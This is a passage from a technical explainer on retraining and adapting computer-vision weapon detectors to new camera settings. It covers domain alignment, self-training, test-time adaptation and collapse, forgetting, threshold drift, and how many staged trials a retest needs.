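where B is the number of images and yᵢ is 1 for new images and 0 for old ones. The program adjusts D to reduce L and adjusts the detector's feature layers to increase it, while the detector also keeps training on the old labels. Suppose indoor lamps give the old frames a yellow tint. D soon relies on the tint, and training then pushes the feature layers to discard it. If D ends up giving every image a probability of 0.5, it is only guessing, and the detector's last layers receive features that look alike in both settings.

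This works less well for small weapons. He, Li and Guo point out in *Differential Alignment for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* that existing methods typically align the two sets of images as a whole and barely distinguish objects from background. A gun 16 pixels across, the average in the real-crime footage of CCTV-Gun, fills about 0.3% of a 320 × 240 frame, so D can learn almost entirely from walls and pavement. Deshmukh and colleagues add that aligning whole images often makes objects and background harder to tell apart, which lowers the detection rate. Zhao and colleagues proved that even perfect alignment can match threats from the old setting with harmless objects from the new one.

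Some methods add another classifier that compares only the candidate regions, but this can't help detect a gun that no candidate region covers. Others alter the pixels instead of the features, for example by making indoor images look like outdoor ones. Kay and colleagues found that the results of one such method varied with how hard the images were to generate.

### Self-training with a teacher and a student

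In self-training, the detector produces its own labels for the new images. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The engineer trains a detector on the labelled old images and makes two copies, the teacher and the student.
2. The teacher processes a new image with only light changes, such as a flip. The program keeps the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8 and treats them as labels.
3. The student receives a heavily altered version of the same image, with changed colours and erased patches, and trains to reproduce those boxes. It also trains on old images with their human labels.
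4. The program moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many thousands of times, and the engineer then keeps the teacher and discards the student. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), most methods of this type set α to 0.999. Each repetition then moves the teacher 0.1% of the way to the student, so if the student stopped changing, the teacher would need about 700 repetitions to cover half the distance. This slow average smooths out erratic updates.

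The procedure can also teach both models to ignore a weapon. Suppose the teacher gives a distant gun in the square a score of 0.6, below the cut-off of 0.8. The gun gets no box, so the student learns to treat that part of the image as background. Training lowers the student's score for the gun, perhaps to 0.4, and the averaging gradually lowers the teacher's score too. Similar guns that used to score 0.82 may then drop below the cut-off and lose their boxes as well. A fixed labelling model, such as the adapted SAM 3 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, can also miss guns, but its mistakes don't make it worse.

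Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would keep the gun, but it would also keep any umbrella the teacher mistakes for a rifle, and the student would learn that mistake. Kay and colleagues write that self-training is sensitive to the cut-off and that both kinds of error harm it. Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, call the coupling between learning and labelling "brittle".

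One alternative is to drop the cut-off and train the student to reproduce the teacher's scores. A gun with a score of 0.6 then keeps a target of 0.6 instead of becoming background. In a test by Kay and colleagues, this raised AP only from 63.7 to 64.0 over three runs, which could be chance. It also doesn't help the student detect a gun that the teacher scores at 0.02.

### Unfair baselines in earlier work

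Kay and colleagues rebuilt five methods for adapting without labels in common software, called Align and Distill (ALDI), and found that much of their reported advantage over unadapted detectors came from unfair comparisons. The adapted detectors had trained with heavily altered images and averaged weights, but the unadapted detectors had not, although neither technique requires images from the new setting. Some earlier papers had reported that adapted detectors scored twice as high as unadapted ones, or even higher than detectors trained on labelled images from the new setting.

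In one standard test, detectors trained on clear street scenes have to work in artificial fog. Adding the two techniques raised the unadapted detector's AP by 7.2 points, even though it had never trained on a foggy image. Under equal conditions, none of the five methods beat a detector trained on labels from the new setting. When the move was from video-game images to real streets, all five did worse than the unadapted detector.

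Kay and colleagues then built ALDI++, a method that combines self-training on the teacher's scores with heavier image changes and a better starting model. It beat the best of the five by 3.5 points in fog, 5.7 points in the move from video games and 0.6 points on sonar images of salmon (2.0 according to the paper's introduction). The salmon test most resembles moving a camera, because the detector trained at one river site and had to work at another. ALDI++ came within 0.9 points of a detector trained on labels from the new site.

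Further tests in fog measured the effect of each mechanism. The detector scored 59.1 without adaptation, 61.7 with alignment alone, 63.7 with self-training alone and 63.9 with both. Alignment also made training less stable, so ALDI++ leaves it out.

Self-training worked only with the right settings. When the program merely flipped and rescaled the student's images, the detector scored 52.6, well below the unadapted detector. Leaving out the old labelled images lowered the self-training score from 64.5 to 59.3, so an owner who deleted the indoor footage after the original training would lose nearly all the benefit of self-training.

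Adaptation also helped less as the underlying models improved. With a newer, transformer-based feature extractor, only ALDI++ and one of the five earlier methods still beat the unadapted detector in fog.

An owner without labels may not get even these gains. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that they used labelled images from the new setting to choose the training settings and the final model, as did all earlier published work on such detectors, so they regard their results as an upper bound. Without labels, an owner could follow the same procedure and not know whether the result was closer to 64.5 or 52.6.

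### Adapting to another X-ray scanner

In December 2025, Heidari and colleagues applied ALDI++ to EDS, the collection of baggage images from three scanners. The table gives mAP for each of the six combinations. The unadapted detector is a Faster R-CNN with an old feature extractor, VGG-16, which ALDI++ also uses. The middle column gives results for the method that Tao and colleagues published with EDS. It was the best earlier method in every combination.

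| Training scanner → new scanner | Unadapted | Tao and colleagues | ALDI++ | Gain from ALDI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 30.9 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 16.8 |
| 2 → 1 | 35.2 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 |
| 1 → 3 | 42.0 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 17.7 |
| 3 → 1 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 18.4 |
| 2 → 3 | 45.8 | 57.8 | 61.1 | 15.4 |
| 3 → 2 | 41.1 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 11.5 |
| Mean | 40.2 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 16.2 |

ALDI++ improved every combination, but the true gains are probably smaller than reported, because the unadapted detector was apparently trained without the altered images and averaged weights that Kay and colleagues consider necessary for a fair comparison. The paper's category scores for an unadapted detector average 49.6. Compared with that average, ALDI++ gains about 7 points and the earlier method about 5.

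The gains were also uneven across categories. AP rose from 16.5 to 41.4 for knives and from 26.5 to 56.8 for scissors, but fell from 85.2 to 77.1 for umbrellas. The category scores for ALDI++ average 62.0, which does not match the 56.4 in the main results, so the exact changes are uncertain. An owner should still check each category after adaptation.

Replacing an old detector may help more than adapting it. Co-DETR, the best of the ten unadapted detectors in the earlier evaluation on EDS, averaged about 65. That is well above the adapted Faster R-CNN, assuming both papers used the same overlap cut-off. Adaptation might also improve a modern detector. ALDI++ averaged 72.5 with a transformer-based extractor, but Heidari and colleagues give no unadapted score for that version, so how much adaptation contributed is unknown.

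### Updating the model during use

Test-time adaptation starts when the detector is already at work. The simplest form uses batch normalisation, a type of layer found in many networks, which rescales each internal feature z:

ẑ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned weights. The adapting system replaces μ and σ with values from its latest batch of images.

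Suppose a feature that responds to edges had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at the entrance, and the edge of a gun gave 12. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer's output was +1. At dusk in the square, every value halves. The gun's edge now gives 6, and normalizing it with the old statistics gives −2, as if the edge were unusually faint. The mean is now 5 and the standard deviation 1, so updating the statistics restores the output to +1.

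TENT, a widely used method, also adjusts γ and β after each batch, to lower the entropy of the model's outputs. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain an output is. An output of 60% "gun" and 40% "phone" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. TENT therefore raises the probability of the answer the model already scores highest, even if that answer is wrong.

Both methods can work well at first. Maharana and colleagues compile results for a classifier tested on small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Its error rate was 43.5% without adaptation, 20.4% with updated statistics and 20.7% with TENT.

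A single camera would provide less reliable statistics than this test. Methods based on batch normalisation generally need at least 64 images per batch. A camera recording ten frames a second takes more than six seconds to collect that many, and the frames would be nearly identical, so their statistics would describe one moment rather than the square in general.

### Collapse over long use

Entropy reaches its minimum of 0 if the model gives every image the same answer with complete confidence. Researchers call it "model collapse" when a model drifts towards giving one or a few answers for all inputs. A threat detector would most likely drift towards "harmless" and miss every weapon, while its overall accuracy stayed high.

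Maharana and colleagues report that TENT's error rate on the damaged photographs can exceed 50% after ten rounds without a reset, which is worse than no adaptation. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran a harder test, in which one kind of damage gradually replaces another. The table shows accuracy in percent for several methods at three levels of difficulty.

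| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| RoTTA | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with full resets on a schedule | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with partial resets when collapse seems likely | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Four of the ten basic methods in the comparison did worse than no adaptation at the easy level, and six did worse at the hard level. Maharana and colleagues describe CoTTA and RoTTA as stable over ten rounds of the shorter test, but in this comparison both fell far below the unadapted model, even at the easy level. A short trial is therefore weak evidence that a method will stay stable over a long one. Lim and colleagues tracked some models for up to 110,000 batches. At 64 images per batch, that is about eight days of footage from one camera at ten frames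 a second.

All of these results are for image classifiers, the subject of most research on continual test-time adaptation. The nearest task with comparable results is segmentation, where the model assigns every pixel to a category. Over ten rounds of street scenes in fog, night, rain and snow, TENT scored 54.2 and the unadapted model scored 56.7. Maharana and colleagues explain that this network has no batch normalisation layers for TENT to adjust. CoTTA, which uses a teacher and a student, scored 59.3.

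A few researchers have adapted object detectors during use. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Adaptation*, keep the main network fixed and update only small add-on modules called adapters. A second network, trained in advance, generates new adapter weights to suit the current scene. To limit forgetting, the method pulls the features of newly detected objects towards the average features of the same class in the old data. They tested it on tasks such as detecting objects in street scenes in changing weather. No one seems to have published a test of collapse in object detectors that ran as long as the one for classifiers, so the risk of collapse in a weapon detector is unmeasured.

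### Resets and rollback

The last two rows of Lim and colleagues' results compare two ways of resetting a model. The first restores all the original weights at fixed intervals, which removes useful adaptation along with the errors. Lim and colleagues instead measure how concentrated the model's answers are on a few classes, and reset when the concentration exceeds its running average. They restore only the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin, and restore more of them when the concentration is further above the average.

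The warning sign used by Lim and colleagues, a fall in entropy, may fail for a threat detector, because a working detector already gives almost all passers-by the same answer. The entropy of a 99.9% to 0.1% split is 0.008, compared with 0.69 for an even split. If the detector stopped finding weapons, the entropy would only fall from 0.008 to 0. Lim and colleagues found that their resets still helped when class shares were uneven, but those tests had many classes, none as rare as an armed passer-by.

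*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a check for collapse in which the model re-classifies a balanced set of stored images, which should reveal the failure more clearly. The researchers added this check to SAR, an existing adaptation method with its own recovery rule. About 9,000 times per run, SAR's rule restored a copy saved at the start of the current kind of damage, when the model was already degraded, and accuracy was 21.6%. With the new check, SAR reset three times per run and reached 38.5%. A different method, which reset eleven times on a fixed schedule, reached 28.6%.

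For a weapon detector, the stored set could contain equal numbers of staged weapons and harmless objects filmed in the square. The owner would run the current model on this set every hour and restore a tested copy if the detection rate fell. SAR's own rule failed, which shows why the owner has to know that the copy is good.

### Deciding when to adapt

Adapting less often takes less computing and leaves fewer opportunities for error. *When to Adapt* (Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger for adaptation in a robot that moves between indoor and outdoor areas. The robot carries 1,626 small adapters, each trained in advance for one kind of place. To adapt, it combines the adapters whose training images most resemble the current scene, without any new training. The robot's task is segmentation, so the results do not show how well the trigger would work for a weapon detector.

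The trigger uses three signals:

- Visual change: the overall appearance of the frames moves away from its recent average.
- Adapter mismatch: the scene is at least twice as far from the nearest loaded adapter as it was just after the last adaptation.
- Semantic drift: the model reports a different mix of objects from the ones in similar past scenes.

If the first signal shows a visual change, the robot adapts when either of the other two signals confirms it. If there is no visual change, the robot adapts only when both of the other signals agree. This prevents a person walking up to the camera from being enough to trigger an adaptation.

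Antonazzi and colleagues tested the trigger on 50 sequences of 16 indoor and outdoor environments. The mean overlap between predicted and true regions was 38.6 without adaptation, 46.2 when the model adapted at every frame (518 times per environment on average) and 44.8 with the trigger (3.9 times). Adapting every 120 frames scored 43.9 with slightly more adaptations, so most of the benefit came from adapting occasionally, and using the trigger to choose when added about a point. A simpler trigger based on entropy fired a few times near the start and then stopped. It scored 38.4, no better than the unadapted model.

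The researchers also ran the system on 2,735 frames recorded indoors and outdoors on a university campus. The visual signal fired 42 times and the system adapted 12 times, at transitions such as leaving a building or entering a laboratory. They give no accuracy score for this run, so it shows that the trigger responded to visible changes but not that the segmentation improved. They also had to lower the mismatch threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 because the mismatch signal never fired at 2.0 with the new camera, which shows that a trigger can also need adjusting for a new setting.

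A method from computer security adds human checks. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, study intrusion detectors that learn only from normal activity and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Their system, OWAD, compares the distribution of the detector's scores on old and new data. If random reshuffling of the two groups would rarely produce such a large difference, it reports a shift in normal behaviour. It then selects a small number of new records for people to label, so this is not adaptation without labels. Finally, it updates the detector while penalising changes to weights that matter for old behaviour that is still normal:

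new loss = usual loss + λ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

where θᵢ is a weight before the update, θᵢ* is the same weight after it, Ωᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Han and colleagues tried OWAD on the logs of a Chinese power grid's control system. On two devices, it found a shift in week 9 and updated the detectors. In week 18, one updated detector gave 154 false alarms instead of 1,678, and the other gave 98 instead of 3,103. On a third device, false alarms rose from 14 in week 1 to 79 in week 18, but OWAD found no significant shift. For one device, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, which an operator checked in half an hour.

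The trial had no known attacks, so nobody can tell whether the updated detectors would have missed more of them. A drop in false alarms doesn't rule this out. In the same paper's test on labelled logs from a supercomputer, a competing method cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,508 but raised the number of missed anomalies from 135 to 552. OWAD cut false alarms to a similar number, 1,491, and also reduced missed anomalies to 120.

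### No fixed version to test

Adapting a model during use makes verification difficult, because a test result applies only to the version tested. A system that updates after every 64 frames, at ten frames a second, produces 13,500 versions a day. It would replace the tested version before a tester could stage a second trial with a weapon. Maharana and colleagues define forgetting in these systems as the loss of properties that the original model "was validated to have before deployment". If the system missed a weapon, investigators could rerun the version that missed it only if the system had saved that version's weights.

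A tester could treat the original weights and the updating rule together as the fixed version, and test how they behave over time. But the outcome then depends on everything the camera has recorded so far, so a whole stream of footage counts as only one trial. In Lim and colleagues' results on the hard level with a transformer model, the unadapted version averaged 14.8%, with a spread of ±0.6 across nine streams. With ROID, the average was similar, at 14.3%, but the spread was ±8.2. A tester would need far more streams to measure the adapting system as precisely as the unadapted one, and each stream would have to be long enough for collapse to appear.

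Owners can reduce the problem by limiting changes to the model. Li and colleagues restrict updates to adapters, and OWAD's penalty discourages changes to important weights. But updating only a few of a model's weights can still change its behaviour a lot. TENT changes only the normalisation layers, a tiny part of the network, and still collapsed.

A full reset to the original weights restores the tested version, so the old test result applies again until the next update. More frequent resets keep the model closer to what the tester measured, but leave less time for adaptation to help. Rollback to a saved copy works similarly if the owner tested that copy.

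Another option is to keep the original model running beside the adapting one and raise an alarm if either does. The pair would catch every weapon the original would catch alone, so adaptation could not lower the detection rate. However, false alarms from the two models would add up, and the original might still perform poorly in the square. Running both also takes more computing power, which is why Antonazzi and colleagues rejected a second model for their robot.

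An owner could also prepare a few versions in advance, such as one for day and one for night, test each of them and let the system switch between them. Every alarm would then come from a tested version, though the owner would also have to test the switching rule. The robot's method is similar, but it blends its adapters in varying proportions, so nobody has tested most of the resulting models. If no prepared version covers a change, a shift trigger could alert the owner instead of updating the model. The owner would then adapt a copy offline, freeze it, test it on staged weapons and harmless footage from the square, and install it only if it passed.

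## Before-and-after tests of what retraining changes

An owner who adapts a copy of a detector offline has two models, the old and the new, and two settings in which to test them. The four possible results form a grid:

| | In the old setting | In the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | The original test, such as the 94.3% precision of Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector | Tests of unchanged detectors, such as the best AP of 11.7 on real crimes in CCTV-Gun |
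| New model | Rarely measured | Retraining experiments, such as the best AP of 56.7 on the same footage after fine-tuning |

Comparing the original and retrained models in the new setting measures the gain from retraining, and comparing them in the old setting measures how much the retrained model has forgotten.

Retraining changes a detector's weights, so earlier test results don't apply to the new model in either the old setting or the new one. Researchers usually test the new model only in the new setting, but Zhao and colleagues tracked the accuracy of their adapted digit classifiers on both the old and new collections.

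The neglected result matters most if the owner installs the new version at the entrance as well as in the square. It can also matter if the new version is used only in the square, because a model retrained on labelled footage from one summer week may have lost something the old model had learned about dim light.

### Forgetting in the old setting

In *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one kind of image after another, without keeping the earlier images. They found that updating all the weights, or only the feature layers, sharply reduced the share of objects the detectors could locate in the other kinds of image.

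One training series began with clean photographs and moved on to versions with artificial noise, blur, weather and digital damage. At the end, a method called ERD scored 52.0 on the original clean photographs, while another called LDB scored 83.9. Their scores on digital damage, which they had learned last, were much closer, at 39.0 and 41.2, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the large difference on clean photographs.

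The researchers' own method scored 87.9 on the clean photographs and about 66 on the digital damage. It freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on for each new kind of image. Before each update g, it removes the part that points in directions important to earlier settings:

g ← g − g M Mᵀ

where the columns of M are those directions. If the old settings depended only on a feature x₁, the method would block changes to how the model uses x₁ but allow changes involving another feature, x₂. The old images are gone, so the method has to estimate M by passing new images through the old add-ons.

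*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports less forgetting when only the setting changes than when the model has to learn new classes. Retraining a threat detector for a move from an entrance to a square under the same rules should therefore cause less forgetting than retraining it for a new list of threats.

### Objects that the new task does not name

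A detector can also get worse at finding objects outside its new task. Bui, Moon and colleagues measured this in *Losing the name before the box* (September 2026). They took detectors pretrained on broad collections and fine-tuned them on three narrow tasks, each with 247 labelled images. The tasks covered 22 kinds of tabletop object, 22 kinds of car part and damage, and three kinds of blood cell. They tested the detectors on everyday photographs from COCO, using 21,861 objects from categories that were not in any of the tasks.

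Their measure, coverage, ignores names. Each detector submits its top 300 candidate regions for an image, and an object counts as covered if at least one region overlaps it by τ or more:

coverage = (number of objects whose best overlap is at least τ) / (number of objects)

On the tabletop task, fine-tuning raised the mAP of OWLv2, a detector that takes object names as text, from 63.79 to 79.77. Its coverage of the unnamed objects fell from 97.96% to 78.00% at an overlap of 0.5, and from 90.06% to 37.82% at 0.7. The adapted model still put a region near most objects, but seldom a tight one. Three other designs also lost coverage:

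| Detector | Task | Points lost at 0.5 | Points lost at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | Tabletop | 20.0 | 52.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Tabletop | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cars | 16.4 | 30.1 |
| YOLOX | Tabletop | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| YOLOX | Cars | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| RF-DETR | Tabletop | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| RF-DETR | Cars | 5.9 | 12.0 |

The largest loss in the study was 63.35 points at 0.7, for YOLOX after training on blood cells. The results are averages over five training runs. OWLv2's runs varied widely, losing between 9.5% and 33.9% of their original coverage at 0.5. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because every comparison on photographs from two other collections also showed a loss.

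Retraining reduced OWLv2's ability to name objects more than its ability to locate them. Its AP on the unnamed objects fell from 55.64 to 7.17, a loss of 87%, while coverage at 0.5 fell by about a fifth. AP alone could not have shown this difference, because missing boxes and wrongly named boxes lower it in the same way.

Much of the lost coverage came from changes in ranking. YOLOX produces 8,400 candidate regions per image, but the coverage test normally counts only 300. In three training runs on the car task, the average loss at an overlap of 0.5 was 17.8 points with 300 regions and 2.4 with all 8,400. The fine-tuned model still produced regions on the objects but ranked them too low to be counted. At an overlap of 0.7, between a third and a half of the loss remained with all the regions counted, because the boxes had moved.

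Bui and colleagues also tested a common explanation for the loss, that fine-tuning teaches a detector to treat unlabelled objects as background. They stopped the training from penalising regions that the old model had confidently recognised as objects. This recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the loss at 0.5, so most of that loss has another cause.

Freezing layers was not a dependable remedy either. Freezing Faster R-CNN's feature layers and retraining its region-proposal stage on cars lowered coverage at 0.7 by 37.0 points, while retraining everything lowered it by 30.1. Kumar and colleagues found that training fewer layers helped their classifiers in other settings, but an owner cannot assume it will protect a detector's ability to find objects.

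Retraining can become a danger at a security site if the rules later change. Suppose an owner fine-tunes a general detector on guns, and the site then bans metal rods. If the detector no longer proposes rods, a second stage that checks each detected object will never examine them. The experiments used everyday objects, though, so they do not show how often this would happen with weapons.

### Why the task's own test misses the loss

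If the task's test set contains no labelled rods, two models can produce identical outputs on it and still behave differently when a rod appears. Measuring recall or calibration instead of mAP won't reveal the difference, because every score depends only on the models' outputs for the same images and labels.

Bui and colleagues report two versions of YOLOX that both scored 18.16 mAP on the car task but covered 61.13% and 72.50% of unnamed objects at 0.7, a difference of 11.37 points. The version with higher coverage came from mixing old and new weights after training, and the other came from a training method that held the weights close to their old values, so these were not two ordinary training runs. Among five ordinary runs with different random seeds, coverage varied by only 2.25 points, but the run with the highest task score had the lowest coverage.

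Choosing the version with the best task score can result in lower coverage. The YOLOX versions compared differed in the number of retrained layers and in the random seed. In pairs of these versions, the one with the higher task score had the higher coverage only 12% to 21% of the time. For RF-DETR, the task score was almost unrelated to coverage.

An owner can check for the loss by running one extra test before adaptation and one after, on a public collection of objects outside the task. Bui and colleagues caution that coverage is only one consequence of a detector's general ability to locate objects, and that a model can lose coverage by reordering its regions while keeping much of that ability. A detector can also pass the coverage test and still fail in use. They used one main pretrained model per design and could compare forgotten names with forgotten locations only for OWLv2 on one task.

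The study also includes a case where fine-tuning made the model worse at the new task. The task covered 20 everyday categories that the pretrained model already detected well, and mAP fell from 74.20 to 55.30. An owner should therefore compare the old and new models in the new setting before looking for subtler damage.

### Mixing the old weights back in

The repair that Bui and colleagues propose needs no further training. For each number in the model, they take a weighted average of its old and new values:

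θ_mixed = 0.25 θ_old + 0.75 θ_new

If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.8 to 0.4, the repair sets it to 0.5. It also mixes the means and standard deviations in the batch normalisation layers, but leaves alone any layer that changed shape because the new task has a different list of classes. The repair raised coverage in all six tested combinations of detector and task. It lowered the task score by less than one point in four of them and by at most 2.47 points in the other two.

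The normalisation statistics accounted for about a third of YOLOX's recovered coverage on cars and more than half on tabletop objects. This complicates the advice to update those statistics in a new setting, the simplest form of test-time adaptation. When the researchers recalculated the statistics from the new task's images and mixed only the weights, the task score was about the same as with the full repair, but coverage at 0.5 was 2.2 to 3.5 points lower.

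On the tabletop task, YOLOX's score fell as the proportion of old values rose, from 79.98 with a quarter to 66.61 with half and 24.18 with three-quarters. An owner should try several proportions and keep one with an acceptable drop in score.

The idea of averaging the old and new networks' weights comes from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Averaging two neural networks usually produces a useless one, because their weights do not correspond, but it often works when one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other. They tested the method on image classifiers and recommended weighting the old and new networks equally. On six pairs of settings, the equal mix beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points in the setting that had supplied no labels, and scored at most 0.3 points lower in the setting that had supplied them.

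None of these experiments measured missed weapons at a fixed false-alarm rate. A mixed model also differs from both the old and new models, so it needs its own tests.

### Newly introduced errors

A retrained model can have a lower error rate than the old one and still fail on cases the old one got right. Suppose the old model is wrong on 500 of 10,000 cases, or 5%. Retraining corrects 300 of those errors but introduces 200 others, so the new model is wrong on 400 cases, or 4%. The error rate has fallen by a fifth, but 2% of all cases are newly wrong, and these make up half of the new model's errors.

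Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such cases negative flips and measure their share of all N test cases:

negative flip rate = (number the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / N

In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on half of the available images and then fine-tuned on all of them. Its error rate fell from 28.58% to 24.92%, but 3.28% of the test images went from right to wrong. Fine-tuning must therefore have corrected another 6.94%.

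Some of these changes are due to chance. When Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same images, the error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of all test images, the first version was right and the second was wrong. Changing the task caused more new errors. When they fine-tuned a 500-class classifier to recognise 1,000 classes, it newly misclassified 7.96% of the test images from the original classes.

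They reduced the problem by penalizing the new model during training when its outputs differed from the old model's, and penalizing it more where the old model was right. For the network trained twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate slightly, to 30.47%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which an updated model can lose the old version's protection against deliberate alterations of particular inputs.

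The owner of a threat detector has to count the cases it newly gets wrong after retraining separately for weapons and harmless objects, because weapons are too rare to have much effect on the overall error rate. Guards may also have learned to rely on the detector to find a particular kind of gun. Testing every new version on a list of cases it must detect would show whether it can still find that gun.

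### Why the old threshold may no longer work

Retraining can change the scale of a detector's scores even if it ranks every object as before. Many detectors turn an internal value z into a score with

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the old model gives a gun z = 1.39, and so a score of 0.80, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.7. If retraining halves every z, the score falls to 0.67 and the gun no longer raises an alarm. AP would not show this change. To get the same alarms as before, the owner would have to lower the threshold to about 0.60.

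Retraining can also stretch the scale. If it doubled every z, an umbrella that used to score 0.65 would score 0.78 and cause a false alarm at a threshold of 0.7. An owner who compares the two models at that threshold would see more detections and more false alarms, and might credit retraining with extra detections that lowering the old model's threshold would also have produced. A fairer comparison sets each model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on one set of harmless footage, then measures detection rates on other footage.

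Bui and colleagues cite Mai and colleagues (2024), who found that much of the apparent forgetting in fine-tuned classifiers came from different score scales for old and new classes. Rescaling the scores can correct this, but it cannot restore coverage if the detector ranks an object's regions below 300 others, because rescaling preserves the order.

### How many trials a retest needs

Once the owner has fixed the weights and the threshold, staged trials can establish a minimum detection rate. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give a formula for the smallest number of trials when the detector must find every threat. For a required detection rate d and a confidence level c,

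n = log(1 − c) / log(d), rounded up

For d = 0.95 and c = 0.95, the formula gives 58.4, so the owner needs 59 trials. A detector with a true rate of 95% would have a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, chance of finding all 59 weapons, and a worse detector would have a smaller chance. Zero misses in 59 trials therefore support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

If the tester allows misses, the test has to be longer. The same binomial method gives these numbers of trials for 95% confidence:

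| Detection rate to establish | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the row and the permitted number of misses before starting. The shortest test often rejects good detectors. A detector with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 weapons, but an 87% chance of missing no more than two in 124.

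A high detection rate in a small test can also mislead. Gilliam and colleagues give the example of 29 detections in 30 trials, or 97%. This result gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above 85%, but only 44% confidence that it is above 95%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the chance of detection stays constant. Fifty-nine frames of one actor walking past the camera are closer to one trial than to 59. If the trials mix easy and hard conditions, with 50 near the camera and nine far away, nine successes at long range support a detection rate there of only about 72%. An owner who needs 95% at long range has to run 59 trials there.

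The result does not carry over to a retrained model or to another setting, so an owner who uses the new model in both places needs 59 successes at the entrance and another 59 in the square. Establishing a success rate of 99.9% would take 2,995 trials without a failure. Gilliam and colleagues advise looking for another way to verify a requirement that strict. A mathematical proof is one possibility for narrowly defined changes to an input.

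### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Testing whether the new model is better than the old one is a different task from establishing a minimum rate. The owner can save many trials by recording staged scenes once and running both models on the recordings. In this paired test, both models see the same scenes, so neither gets an easier set by chance. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites work showing that pairing can give tighter bounds on the difference between two models than separate confidence intervals for each.

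Suppose the old model finds 170 of 200 weapons and the new one finds 180. If each had faced a different set of 200, a gap at least this large would arise about 13% of the time between equally good models. A paired test uses the same 200 weapons for both models and counts only the cases where they disagree. Say the new model finds 14 weapons that the old one missed, and misses four that the old one found. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time.

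The same totals could also arise if the new model found all 30 weapons that the old one missed, but missed 20 that the old one found. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement would be weak. All 20 of the new model's misses would also be errors introduced by retraining.

### Choosing among versions with one test set

Recorded scenes are easy to reuse, so an owner may test ten or fifty retrained versions on them and keep the best. The chosen version's score is too high on average, because picking the highest score favours versions that happen to suit the test cases as well as versions that are better.

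*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows how choosing the best of 50 candidates on a 200-case test set can inflate the winner's score. The winner scored 92.0% on the test set used to select it and 86.0% in a separate procedure that kept another 200 cases untouched until the end. Chance would produce a gap of about this size. If 50 models all have a true accuracy of 86% and make independent errors, each score on 200 cases has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the highest of the 50 scores is on average about 5.5 points too high. Retrained versions of one detector tend to make similar errors, which reduces this inflation.

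Repeated attempts also weaken the 59-trial test, even with fresh trials each time. A detector with a true rate of 95% has a 4.8% chance of passing any one test. If the owner retrains it ten times without improving it and tests each version on 59 new trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%.

Reusing a test set becomes more harmful when developers use each result to decide what to change next. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer submitted 50 changes and learned only whether each had passed. When the tester applied the usual standard each time, with a 10% chance of wrongly approving a change, at least one worse model was approved in 75% of the simulations.

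A tester can prevent this by making each test stricter. The developer's next submission may depend on every earlier pass or failure, so 15 rounds contain 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. A standard correction divides the permitted 10% chance of approving any unacceptable change among all of them, which makes approval very difficult. Feng and colleagues instead reassign a successful test's share to later tests and account for the similarity between versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases, 15 rounds and mostly useful changes, their best method approved 5.5 changes on average, compared with two under the standard correction. Both methods stayed within the 10% limit.

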